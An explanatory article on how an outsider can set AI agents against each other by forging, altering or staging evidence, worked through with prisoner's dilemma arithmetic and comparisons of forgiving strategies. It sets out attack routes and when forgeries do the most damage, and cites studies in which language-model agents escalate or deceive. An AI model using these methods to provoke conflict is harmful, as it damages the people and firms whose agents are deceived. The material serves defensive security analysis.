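# Third-party interference that provokes conflict between AI agents

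## How an outsider can set two AI agents against each other

In third-party interference, an outsider feeds false or inflammatory evidence to AI agents that deal with each other, so that one comes to treat the other as hostile. The outsider can be any party other than the two agents. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf. A language-model agent runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The subject draws on game theory, which studies when self-interested players cooperate, and on computer security, which studies forged and altered messages.

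Suppose two clinics each use an AI agent to buy surgical gloves. The agents have agreed to place one large order a month at a bulk price, with the delivery going into a shared store from which each clinic draws half. The first clinic's agent then receives a message that appears to come from the second clinic's agent and says the second clinic has reserved the whole of the next delivery. A competing buyer who wants the supplier's capacity wrote the message. To keep its clinic supplied, the first agent empties the store. The second agent finds the store empty and a genuine record showing that the first agent emptied it, so it takes the whole of the next delivery. By the third month, neither agent pays into the joint order, and both clinics pay more for gloves than they did before. The hostile acts that followed the false message were all real, and each agent could justify its own with accurate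 logs.

*SoK* (2026), short for "systematization of knowledge", surveys the security of trade that agents carry out on behalf of people and firms. It raises the question of how one agent can verify another's identity in a marketplace, and it warns that language-model agents may yield to persuasion and slanted framing in a negotiation. The adversary it describes wants better terms from the victim, while the competing buyer in the glove example wants the two victims to stop dealing with each other, which takes less bargaining skill and only one believable lie.

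### From a false signal to a spiral

The glove deal collapses in four steps: an outsider produces a false signal, one agent forms a wrong belief about the other, that agent retaliates, and the other retaliates in turn. The two are then in a retaliation spiral, a run of hostile acts in which each responds to the one before. "Belief" here means only the information about the counterpart that an agent acts on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, similarly uses words like "planning" and "negotiating" to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying human-like understanding.

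The sequence can fail at any step. An agent that checks cryptographic signatures may discard the forged message. An agent that accepts the message may still do nothing, because the loss is small or a person has to approve the response. If it does retaliate, the other agent may not respond in kind. Evidence that agents believe a forgery therefore doesn't establish that they would punish anyone for it, and experiments on punishment provide little evidence of how easily an outsider could trigger it. No known experiment has tested the whole sequence by having an outsider forge a signal between two language-model agents and measuring the retaliation, so the case has to rest on evidence about separate steps.

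An outsider has five routes to the opening step:

- It can forge a message, writing something new and putting one agent's name on it.
- It can alter a genuine message in transit, so that the receiver reads something the sender never wrote.
- It can impersonate an agent, holding that agent's identity through a whole exchange.
- It can stage an act, such as deleting a file or draining a store, and leave traces that put the blame on one of the two agents (a false flag).
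- It can make a public provocation, speaking openly to both agents in the hope that each will then expect aggression from the other.

Unlike the other methods, public provocation doesn't require the outsider to hide who is speaking, so checking the sender's identity doesn't protect against it.

Some of these routes are already in use. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes insecure communication between agents in its ten main risks for agent applications and reports that spoofed messages have "misdirected entire clusters" of agents. Reid and colleagues describe a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that let anyone edit any post without logging in, so a post could change after other agents had read and vetted it. Both cases concern false signals and, at most, the actions that follow directly from them, but neither involves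 conflict between agents.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) lists corporate competitors, states, criminal organisations and ideologically motivated groups among the likely attackers. A rival bidder gains whatever contract, customer or supplier capacity a broken deal frees up. A hostile state might gain more from a quarrel between two of its adversaries than from attacking either. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva think it highly likely that state or non-state actors will try to hack the interactions between agents. The aims they list are theft of information, computer viruses, disinformation and sabotage. Provoking a fight between agents would be a form of sabotage, though they do not single it out.

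A buyer facing colluding sellers has a motive that is harder to condemn. Reid and colleagues describe an online marketplace where each seller's pricing agent learns, without communicating with the others, that competitors match any price cut and often follow a price rise, so prices settle well above the competitive level. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. A buyer could profit from a false report that one seller had cut its price, if the report set off a price war. The conflict would then be ordinary competition, and other customers would gain from it too.

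### Why cooperation depends on what each agent sees

Game theorists usually study this kind of relationship through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. In the glove deal, cooperating means drawing half the store and defecting means emptying it. With the standard payoffs, the first agent's score written first, the game looks like this:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
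|---|---|---|
| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), language models play ten-round games with these payoffs, either against fixed strategies or against an identically configured copy of themselves.

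Repeating a game gives players a reason to cooperate, because a player who defects in one round can suffer for it in a later one. The players must not know which round is the last, or they would have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) deals with this by running thirty rounds while telling the model only that there is a good chance of another.

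The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last observed move. It became famous around 1980, when it won computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Let *w* be the probability that another round follows the present one. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates expects a total of 3/(1 − *w*). A player who always defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which is no better than cooperating once *w* reaches 1/2. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − *w*²), which is no better than cooperating once *w* reaches 2/3. With these payoffs, neither of two tit-for-tat players can gain by changing strategy as long as the chance of another round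 is at least 2/3.

All of this assumes that each player sees what the other really did. The threat of punishment sustains cooperation, but tit-for-tat responds to the last *observed* move, so a false report of defection triggers retaliation just as readily as a real defection. An outsider who can insert one false "defect" into an agent's record of the other's moves can therefore choose when that agent retaliates, without changing its goals or reasoning. The damage may also last, since *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* cites earlier experiments in which trust was hard to restore after a betrayal, for both people and language models.

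### Error, interference and quarrels that were already there

Game theorists had reason to worry about false observations long before anyone worried about forgery. They use "noise" to mean random error in making or observing moves, which takes two forms. In an implementation error, a player makes a move it did not intend. For example, an agent means to order half the gloves, but a software bug makes it order all of them. In a misperception, a player makes the move it intended, but the other player sees a different one.

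An implementation error and a misperception can look alike to the injured party, but they leave the players in different positions. After an implementation error, both players' records show the same defection, so the player at fault can work out why it is being punished and accept it. After a misperception, the records differ. The player who cooperated sees an unprovoked attack and, based on its own record, has every reason to retaliate. An outsider who forges a message creates a misperception on purpose, while one who hijacks an agent and makes it actually defect creates something closer to an implementation error.

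*From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies, uses a design that comes close to testing whether an outsider can set two agents against each other. The experimenter dictates how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma went, and two language-model agents then choose their next moves. To imitate a forger, an experimenter would have to give the two agents conflicting accounts of the same round.

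Deliberate interference differs from noise because someone chooses when it happens. Random error makes defection look like cooperation as well as the reverse, and it affects trivial rounds as often as important ones. An outsider can make only cooperation look like defection, wait until the stakes are high, and interfere more when the agents begin to cooperate again. Agents face some error even without interference. If one observed move in a hundred is wrong, about 45 percent of thirty-round games between two players will contain at least one mistake. Forgiving strategies can recover from much of this random error, but a strategy tuned to a random error rate is not guaranteed to work against errors that an adversary selects.

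Reid and colleagues point out that agents from different organisations can also misunderstand each other because they interpret a data field, such as "deadline" or "authorised", differently. Each agent acts correctly on its own reading, but the other sees a breach. This kind of misunderstanding is neither random nor malicious, and it will recur until someone fixes the definition.

Reid and colleagues think that in open settings, where nobody vouches for a new counterparty, agents can no longer distinguish poor coordination from an attack. Part of their evidence is a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which the agents playing deceivers won 70 percent of games, even though the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging about detection. In its experiments, language-model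 agents negotiated repeatedly while one participant secretly tried to block agreement. Agents that kept explicit trust estimates identified the saboteur within a few games, but agreement rates improved, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the researchers guided the agents to use those estimates. In both studies the deceiver takes part directly and can be judged by its own behaviour. An outsider who forges messages in another agent's name could make trust estimates harmful, because the innocent agent would lose trust for what the forger did.

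Agents can also come into conflict without an outsider. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine a case in which one state's offensive cyber agent and another state's defensive one each learn that aggression works best, and the two sides end up trading escalating cyberattacks. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report experimental examples. In simulations where language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, even the most advanced models sustained the shared resource only 54 percent of the time. In a simulation by Rivera and colleagues where agents ran eight nation-states, all five models tested showed some escalation, even when peaceful alternatives were available.

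An outsider has provoked a conflict only if the agents would not have fought without the false signal. If they would have fought anyway, the outsider at most affected the timing. The distinction is not always clear, because in a prisoner's dilemma each agent already has an incentive to defect, and a forger works by seeming to confirm an agent's existing fear that the other will defect.

### How the main threat surveys classify it

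In their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems, Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal, conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, and collusion is unwanted cooperation. They define conflict broadly, as any outcome between parties with partly overlapping interests that could be made better for one party without being made worse for another. The ruined glove deal fits this definition. But they list only social dilemmas, military uses, and coercion and extortion as instances of conflict, and don't include an outsider provoking the parties.

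The report comes closest to this subject in a separate chapter on security. Security is one of seven "risk factors" that can lead to any of the three failures. The chapter briefly mentions attacks that aim to thwart cooperation and notes that weak authentication can make false flags easier. It also recommends testing whether cooperation among networked agents survives malicious adversaries.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set out a research agenda for multi-agent security, the study of threats that arise or grow when AI agents interact. They give what they call a non-exhaustive list of ten classes of threat. One class is conflict, which they attribute to the agents' own mixed incentives. They mention false flags under a different class, cascade attacks, where a local compromise spreads through a system. They also warn that investigators may mistake a benign agent for a malicious one, which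 is what a false flag is meant to cause. None of the ten classes combines these elements as provoked conflict.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposes a long list of threats missing from OWASP's guide. The list includes agents that attack each other because their objectives compete, but it also omits outsiders who give agents a reason to attack each other.

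The omission matters mostly for defence. To address conflict, Hammond and colleagues recommend better incentives, ways of building trust and more cooperative dispositions. For security, they recommend secure protocols, monitoring and adversarial testing. The two clinics needed measures of both kinds: a check on who had sent the message, and an agent less ready to empty the store because of it.

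## One forged defection between two tit-for-tat players

One false report can lower the payoffs of two agents that follow tit-for-tat, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose agents A and B play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. Both cooperate in round 1, but an outsider shows B a false report that A defected. In round 2, B retaliates, while A cooperates again because it saw B cooperate.

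| Round | A plays | B plays | What B sees A play | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate | cooperate | defect (forged) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | cooperate | defect | cooperate | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | defect | cooperate | defect | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperate | defect | cooperate | 0 | 5 |

The two then take turns defecting until the game ends. Only B's move in round 2 rests on a false belief. A defects in round 3 because B really defected in round 2, and B defects in round 4 because A really defected in round 3. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) point out in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* that after a misperception, the players' memories disagree only for as long as those memories reach back, which is one round for tit-for-tat. A correction that reaches B before its second move prevents the alternating defections, but a later one changes nothing, because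 by then B is responding to A's real moves.

A second forgery does far more harm. In round 2, A cooperates and B defects. If the outsider again makes A's move look like a defection to B, both players defect in round 3, A because of B's real defection and B because of the forged one. Each then copies the other's defection for the rest of the game.

| | How the 100 rounds go | A's total | B's total | Joint total |
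|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgery | 100 rounds of mutual cooperation | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| One forgery, in round 1 | 1 round of mutual cooperation, 50 in which only B defects, 49 in which only A defects | 3 + 0 + 245 = 248 | 3 + 250 + 0 = 253 | 501 |
| Two forgeries, in rounds 1 and 2 | 1 round of mutual cooperation, 1 in which only B defects, 98 of mutual defection | 3 + 0 + 98 = 101 | 3 + 5 + 98 = 106 | 207 |

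The first forgery lowers the pair's combined score by 99 points, and the second lowers it by another 294. Taking turns to defect is a fairly mild punishment with these payoffs, since the pair still earns 5 points a round, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. In both cases A, which did nothing wrong, finishes 5 points behind B, which defected first in response to the forgery.

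These totals hold only if B receives the forged move and believes it. They cover only the retaliation and the spiral, and they apply only to players that follow tit-for-tat exactly, which language-model agents may not do.

### Two separate threads of moves

Two tit-for-tat players produce two separate chains of copied moves. In one, B copies A's round 1 move in round 2, A copies that move in round 3, and so on. In the other, A copies B's round 1 move in round 2, and B copies that move in round 3. One forgery turns one chain from cooperation to defection and leaves the other intact, so the players take turns defecting.

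To end the remaining cooperation, the outsider has to misreport the move of whichever player is cooperating. In round 2, A is cooperating, so the outsider deceives B again. If it waited until round 3, it would have to deceive A about B's move.

*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions (2025)* notes that without errors, players who remember only the last round can settle into a fixed cycle. Two tit-for-tat players have three such cycles: constant cooperation, constant defection and alternation. They never switch cycles on their own, so a forgery has a lasting effect even if the outsider then disappears.

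If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, their moves form a single chain of replies. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a version of this game in which a player can give up 1 point to give the other 3. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, both keep defecting until another mistake happens. Without errors, each would earn 200 points over 100 rounds. If A moves first and an outsider makes A's opening cooperation look like a defection, A ends the game with −1 point and B with 3. In many negotiations between agents, each side also replies to the other's last message, so one forgery may be enough to cause continuous mutual defection, which takes two in the simultaneous game.

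### What random errors do

Now suppose that there is no outsider, but each player misreads the other's move with a small probability *e*, independently of the other player's errors. After any round the pair is in one of four states, written with A's move first: CC, CD, DC or DD, where C stands for cooperate and D for defect. The current state is all that matters for the probabilities of the next one, which makes the process a Markov chain. These are its transition probabilities:

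| From | to CC | to CD | to DC | to DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − *e*)² | *e*(1 − *e*) | *e*(1 − *e*) | *e*² |
| CD | *e*(1 − *e*) | *e*² | (1 − *e*)² | *e*(1 − *e*) |
| DC | *e*(1 − *e*) | (1 − *e*)² | *e*² | *e*(1 − *e*) |
| DD | *e*² | *e*(1 − *e*) | *e*(1 − *e*) | (1 − *e*)² |

In the CD row, A has just seen B defect and B has just seen A cooperate, so if neither misreads the other's move, the next state is DC. If only A misreads, both cooperate, and if only B misreads, both defect. If both misread, the pair stays in CD.

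Each row and each column adds up to 1. For the CC column, the sum is (1 − *e*)² + 2*e*(1 − *e*) + *e*², which is (1 − *e* + *e*)². So if the four states are equally likely in one round, each with probability 1/4, they are equally likely in the next round too. When *e* is above 0 and below 1, the chain can get from any state to any other in one step, so it converges to this distribution from any starting state. In the long run, each player therefore averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round for any such *e*. Implementation errors give the same result, because tit-for-tat copies a mistaken move just as it copies a misperceived one.

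Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, reported that tit-for-tat's performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels" and proposed some unconditional generosity as the remedy. In Axelrod's tournaments, held shortly before, every player had seen every move correctly. Glynatsi, in *Another side of Tit For Tat* (2017), explains Molander's result to mean that, under noise, a tit-for-tat player does no better against another tit-for-tat player than against one who cooperates or defects at random with equal probability. Glynatsi simulated 500-round matches at a range of noise levels and found the same result.

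Axelrod and Douglas Dion discussed the problem of noise in a 1988 review, and others tested it in new tournaments. Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991), in *When in Doubt*, ran a noisy tournament in which tit-for-tat did rather poorly and strategies that returned more cooperation than they received did well. Bendor (1993), in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, described the exchanges that errors set off as "vendettas", but objected that earlier work had looked only at particular strategies and could not show that noise harms cooperation in general. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, show that when tit-for-tat plays itself with noise, its long-run average payoff is the mean of the four prisoner's dilemma payoffs, whatever their values.

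Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that human players also cooperated less when noise occurred and their partner followed strict tit-for-tat.

The long run can be very long, though. Each thread flips between cooperation and defection with probability *e* per round, so the chance that a player cooperates after *n* further rounds is

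(1 + (1 − 2*e*)ⁿ)/2.

The probability that a player cooperates starts at 1 and falls towards 1/2. The time this takes is proportional to 1/*e*, where *e* is the chance of misreading a move, so rare errors do serious damage only in long games. Over 100 rounds, each player can expect about 262 points if players misread one move in a hundred and about 295 if they misread one in a thousand, compared with 300 without errors.

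### Why a chosen error does more than a random one

An error rate of one in a hundred means about two errors in a 100-round game, the same number as in the worst case above. Two random errors leave each player with about 262 points on average, compared with 101 and 106 when the errors are chosen.

Most of the gap comes from random errors that repair the damage. When the players are alternating, misreading the cooperator's move leads to mutual defection, but misreading the defector's move restores cooperation. Random noise produces both kinds of error equally often. Starting from cooperation, it takes four errors on average to reach mutual defection, or about 200 rounds if one move in a hundred is misread. The next error, after about 50 more rounds on average, ends the mutual defection. An outsider needs only two forgeries, one in each of two consecutive rounds, to cause mutual defection,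 because it never makes the errors that restore cooperation.

At any error rate up to one half, random noise leaves the expected score at or above 2.25 a round, because errors end conflict as well as cooperation. The outsider, however, can hold the players at 1. If there is also background noise, it will occasionally release them from mutual defection, but the outsider can restore it with one more forgery. With one misreading in a hundred, this takes roughly one forgery every 50 rounds.

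If every round is worth the same, the outsider should make its two forgeries as early as possible, because each round of delay leaves the pair about 4 points better off. Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, models an outsider that can cause a collapse now or later, and whose payoff is the gap between what two players would earn by cooperating and what they actually earn. In this model, the outsider does better to wait when the gains from cooperation are growing fast enough, and it may even benefit from keeping the relationship alive but fragile in the meantime.

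Hirota's outsider changes how much each player cares about the other's payoff instead of forging signals, so only the reasoning about timing applies here. By that reasoning, a competing buyer might leave the two clinics alone while their joint orders grew, then interfere just before the largest one. Waiting would be easy if both clinics played tit-for-tat, because their cooperation is equally vulnerable in every round and the outsider doesn't have to do anything to keep it vulnerable.

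### Players that never forgive

Against some strategies, a single forgery is enough to cause permanent mutual defection. A grim-trigger player cooperates until it observes one defection and then defects forever. If A and B both play this way and an outsider shows B a false defection in round 1, B defects from round 2 and A from round 3. A ends with 101 and B with 106, the same totals that two forgeries produce against tit-for-tat players. Only one of the players has to use grim trigger. If B does and A plays tit-for-tat, the totals are the same. If A does and B plays tit-for-tat, B cooperates again in round 3 while A defects, and both defect from round 4. Each then ends with 105.

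Grim trigger's harshness makes it better than tit-for-tat at deterring real defectors. Tit-for-tat deters a player from alternating between defection and cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3. Alternating doesn't work against grim trigger, which never returns to cooperation, so a chance of 1/2 is enough to deter defection. But the same harshness makes grim trigger easier for an outsider to exploit, because one forged defection ends cooperation permanently.

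Zagorsky and colleagues compared how much errors hurt different strategies in their turn-taking game, where players made the wrong move 5 percent of the time. Over 100 rounds, two players who always cooperated earned 190 points each, two tit-for-tat players 104.5, and two grim players 28.1. Even so, when the researchers simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, 18 percent of starting points led to a population of grim players. That share rose to 52 percent when cooperation gave the other player only twice what the cooperator gave up.

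### When the score gives the forgery away

In the 100-round example, B could have detected the forgery from its own score. B cooperated in round 1 and scored 3 points, but it would have scored 0 if A had defected. With these payoffs, a player can always work out the other's move this way. A player that cooperated scores 3 if the other cooperated and 0 if the other defected, and a player that defected scores 5 or 1 respectively. The forgery works only if B cannot make this inference in time or does not try to.

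There are ordinary reasons why it might not. In the glove deal, the first clinic's agent emptied the store before the next delivery arrived, and only that delivery could have shown that the second clinic had not reserved all of it. Results may also vary too much to interpret. A firm whose sales fall cannot easily tell whether a competitor has secretly cut its price or customers are buying less. Evans and Sesmero tested this kind of uncertainty in a laboratory experiment and found that noisy payoffs inhibited cooperation (*Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2022).

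Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, use a model that rules out the inference. Each player receives a private signal, good or bad, about the other's move, and its score depends only on that signal and its own move. A player who cooperates and gets a bad signal scores 0 even if the other cooperated too, so the player can't tell from its score that the signal was wrong.

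An outsider would have to control the result as well as the report to create this situation, for example by stealing the clinic's gloves and forging the message that blames the other clinic. B would then lose the points as well as being deceived. Its total would fall to 250 after one forgery and 99 after two, while A's would stay at 248 and 101.

Even without a revealing score, B might avoid the conflict by reasoning about the signal. Suppose B is confident that A intends to cooperate and knows that signals are sometimes wrong. A bad signal in round 1 is then more likely to be an error than a real defection, so B does better to ignore it than to start a fight. But if A knows that B will reason this way, A can defect in round 1 and expect no punishment. More accurate signals don't remove the problem as long as they remain private and imperfect, because a player who is sure of the other's cooperation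 will still attribute a bad signal to error.

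## Strategies that forgive, and how much interference they absorb

If a player punishes every reported defection, an outsider can start a fight with a false report, but a player that ignores all reports lets its partner cheat. Forgiving strategies lie between these extremes, because they sometimes cooperate after an observed defection or return to cooperation soon after punishing one. We can compare them using the test case from the last section, in which an outsider makes A's cooperation in round 1 look like a defection to B. Two tit-for-tat players lost 99 points over 100 rounds in that case.

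### Forgiving at random

Generous tit-for-tat grew out of Molander's proposal to add some unconditional generosity. It follows tit-for-tat, except that it still cooperates with a fixed probability *q* after an observed defection. In the test case, B retaliates in round 2 with probability 1 − *q*. If it does, A sees a real defection and retaliates in round 3 with the same probability. The exchange stops as soon as one of them forgives.

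The best value of *q* depends on how much forgiveness a real defector could exploit. Let *T* be the score for defecting against a cooperator (5 here), *R* the score for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for cooperating against a defector (0). A partner who defects once and then cooperates again gains *T* − *R*, or 2 points. In the next round it loses *R* − *S*, or 3 points, if the generous player retaliates. The single defection doesn't pay as long as *q* is at most 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*). A partner who defects in every round averages *qT* + (1 − *q*)*P*, which is no better than cooperating as long as *q* is at most (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*). The most forgiving a player can be without rewarding either kind of defector is

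*q* = min(1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)) = min(1/3, 1/2) = 1/3.

With this value, the forgery causes 2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2 further defections on average. Each lowers the pair's combined score by 1 point, so the pair loses 2 points instead of 99. On average, B makes 1.2 of the defections and A makes 0.8, so A loses the full 2 points and B breaks even. B's total therefore gives it no reason to look for a forger.

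The formula assumes that the relationship continues indefinitely. If another round follows with probability *w*, punishment is less certain and the limit on *q* falls to 1 − 2/(3*w*). That is about 26 percent when *w* is 0.9 and zero when *w* is 2/3, the point below which tit-for-tat stops deterring defection. The average damage from an early forgery stays at 2 points throughout this range because, as *w* falls, retaliation becomes more likely but so does the game ending before it happens. Those 2 points are a larger share of the pair's expected total in a shorter relationship, about 3 percent when *w* is 0.9 and 11 percent when it is 2/3.

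### Waiting, or changing course after a bad result

Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two observed defections in a row, so a single forgery has no effect on it. Two forgeries in consecutive rounds make B defect once. A doesn't retaliate, and the pair loses 1 point. With three forgeries in a row, the pair loses 3 points. Four in a row end cooperation permanently. B defects from round 3, A defects from round 5, and from then on each sees only real defections. Over 100 rounds the pair loses 386 points, nearly as much as two tit-for-tat players lose to two forgeries.

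Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good result (3 or 5 points) and changes it after a bad one (0 or 1). In other words, it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If both players use it and B believes the forged report, the game goes like this:

| Round | A plays | B plays | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperate (B sees "defect") | cooperate | 6 |
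| 2 | cooperate | defect | 5 |
| 3 | defect | defect | 2 |
| 4 | cooperate | cooperate | 6 |

After two bad rounds, the players cooperate again. The joint loss is 5 points, and again A bears all of it. A player can also follow this strategy using only its own score, so a forged report has no effect unless the outsider also changes the result.

Zagorsky and colleagues point out that when players take turns, win-stay, lose-shift is no better than tit-for-tat at recovering from errors. The strategy they call Forgiver recovers by defecting once after it sees a defection and then cooperating again, whatever the other player has done in the meantime. After one forgery, B defects once, A defects once in reply, and both go back to cooperating. In the study's noisy 100-round games, two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each, compared with 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players.

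*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to games with a deadline, such as online auctions. Players can revise their choices at random moments, and only the final choices count. After a deviation from the cooperative plan, a player defects for a set fraction of the remaining time and then returns to the plan.

An early forgery does little harm under this rule because the players have time to recover, but a late one can spoil the outcome. Suppose retaliation lasts for half the remaining time and the players can expect *x* more chances to revise. The probability that B makes its last revision while retaliating is e^(−*x*/2) − e^(−*x*), which peaks at one in four when *x* is about 1.4. An outsider would therefore do best to act near the deadline, while B still has time to react.

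### Why contrition doesn't help the falsely accused

Contrite tit-for-tat repairs quarrels by having the player at fault accept its punishment. Each player tracks both players' "standing". A player loses good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only when the defector is in good standing and the other player isn't, and a contrite player defects only then.

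Suppose A defects by accident in round 1. This puts A in bad standing, so it cooperates in round 2 while B retaliates. A then regains good standing, B never lost it, and both cooperate from round 3. The accident and the punishment together lower the pair's combined score by 2 points, and the players finish with equal scores.

Now suppose A cooperated and an outsider forged the report. B retaliates in round 2, believing it has justification. A's records show that both players were in good standing, so A sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates in round 3. B thinks the matter was settled in round 2, so it sees A's retaliation as unprovoked too. Neither player atones, because A did nothing wrong and B doesn't know that its first retaliation was unjustified. They take turns defecting from then on, as two tit-for-tat players would, and lose the same 99 points.

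Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theory. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective against players that had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. But the noise they studied was random error in carrying out a choice. When the error is a forged report between two players of the same kind, contrition does much worse than generosity or Pavlov.

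Yi and colleagues designed a strategy that repairs a player's own mistakes and that no opponent can exploit repeatedly. The player normally uses tit-for-tat. When it notices its own error, it does the opposite of the other player's last move until cooperation returns, or until the other player defects twice in a row while it cooperates. If two such players face a single forgery, neither has made an error of its own, so the repair never starts and they take turns defecting. Yi and colleagues note that a later accidental move can end this cycle if misperceptions are much rarer than such accidents, but an outsider can forge moves more often than that.

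Contrition would work if both players trusted the same record of moves. If B learned after round 2 that A had cooperated all along, B would be the player in bad standing and would accept A's retaliation in round 3. The total loss would be 2 points.

### One forgery every ten rounds

An outsider that can forge one message can often forge more. The table shows the pair's joint loss over 100 rounds, out of 600 points, for a single forgery and for a forgery every ten rounds, starting in round 1. The outsider always targets the player where a forgery has the most effect.

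| Both players use | One forgery | One every ten rounds | Forgeries needed to end cooperation for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 99 | 366 | 2 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 99 | 366 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 50 | no number is enough |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | about 20 | no number is enough |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | 0 | 4, in consecutive rounds |

Tit-for-two-tats comes out best in the middle columns only because the forgeries are evenly spaced. An outsider with the same ten forgeries could cause a loss of 386 points by using four in a row at the start. Generous tit-for-tat is less sensitive to the pattern. If the outsider deceives both players in the same round, the average loss is 5.6 points, compared with 4 for two separate forgeries. Even if every report in every round falsely shows a defection, each player still cooperates a third of the time and averages 1.89 points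 per round, compared with 1 point under constant mutual defection. The players recover once the forgeries stop.

Two players using win-stay, lose-shift also recover, but an outsider with complete control of their reports can hold them at 1 point each. Once both are defecting, the outsider has to report each defection as cooperation, so that both players think they are doing well and keep defecting. This takes two false reports every round, which gives the players many chances to catch the outsider.

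All these figures treat every round as equally valuable, but one order of gloves might be worth ten times as much as the others. A forgery just before that order would make a generous player defect on it with probability 2/3, and the other clinic would lose 20 points on average. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the outsider would do the most damage by forging two rounds before the large order, so that both clinics defect on it and together lose 40 points. Forgiveness limits how long a quarrel lasts, but it gives little protection when most of the value lies in one transaction.

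### Filtering out probable accidents

The strategies so far treat every unexpected defection alike. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes the Derived Belief Strategy, a program that first checks whether the defection fits the other player's past behaviour. It builds a model of the other player from simple rules, such as "after a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperates". The program treats a rule as fixed once the other player has followed it several times without exception.

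If a move then breaks the rule, the program starts counting violations but keeps choosing its own moves as if the rule still held. The count returns to zero as soon as the other player follows the rule again. If the count passes a threshold, the program treats the change in the other player as real and begins to revise its model.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 tournament with 165 entrants. Each game lasted 200 rounds, and each move had a 10 percent chance of being switched to its opposite. Seven of the nine versions finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs that each had 19 others sacrificing their own scores to help it. Tit-for-two-tats came 30th and tit-for-tat 33rd.

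Against opponents outside those teams, the best version of the filter reached mutual cooperation in 54 percent of rounds, almost the same as tit-for-two-tats (55 percent) and far more than tit-for-tat (33 percent). It also lost less to defectors, cooperating with a defecting opponent in 15 percent of rounds, compared with 20 percent for each of the other two.

The tournament tested only implementation errors. Au and Nau mention a rerun of Axelrod's second tournament that tested misperceptions instead. Players misread 10 percent of moves, and tit-for-tat came sixth out of 21.

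A crude version of this kind of repair appeared in Axelrod's second tournament, in the 1980s. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the repetitions, and an entry by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 percent. Borufsen's entry plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to break out of alternating defections and mutual defection, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile. The tournament added no errors, so these repairs were needed less than they would be under noise. When Knight and colleagues added noise, several lesser-known entries performed strongly.

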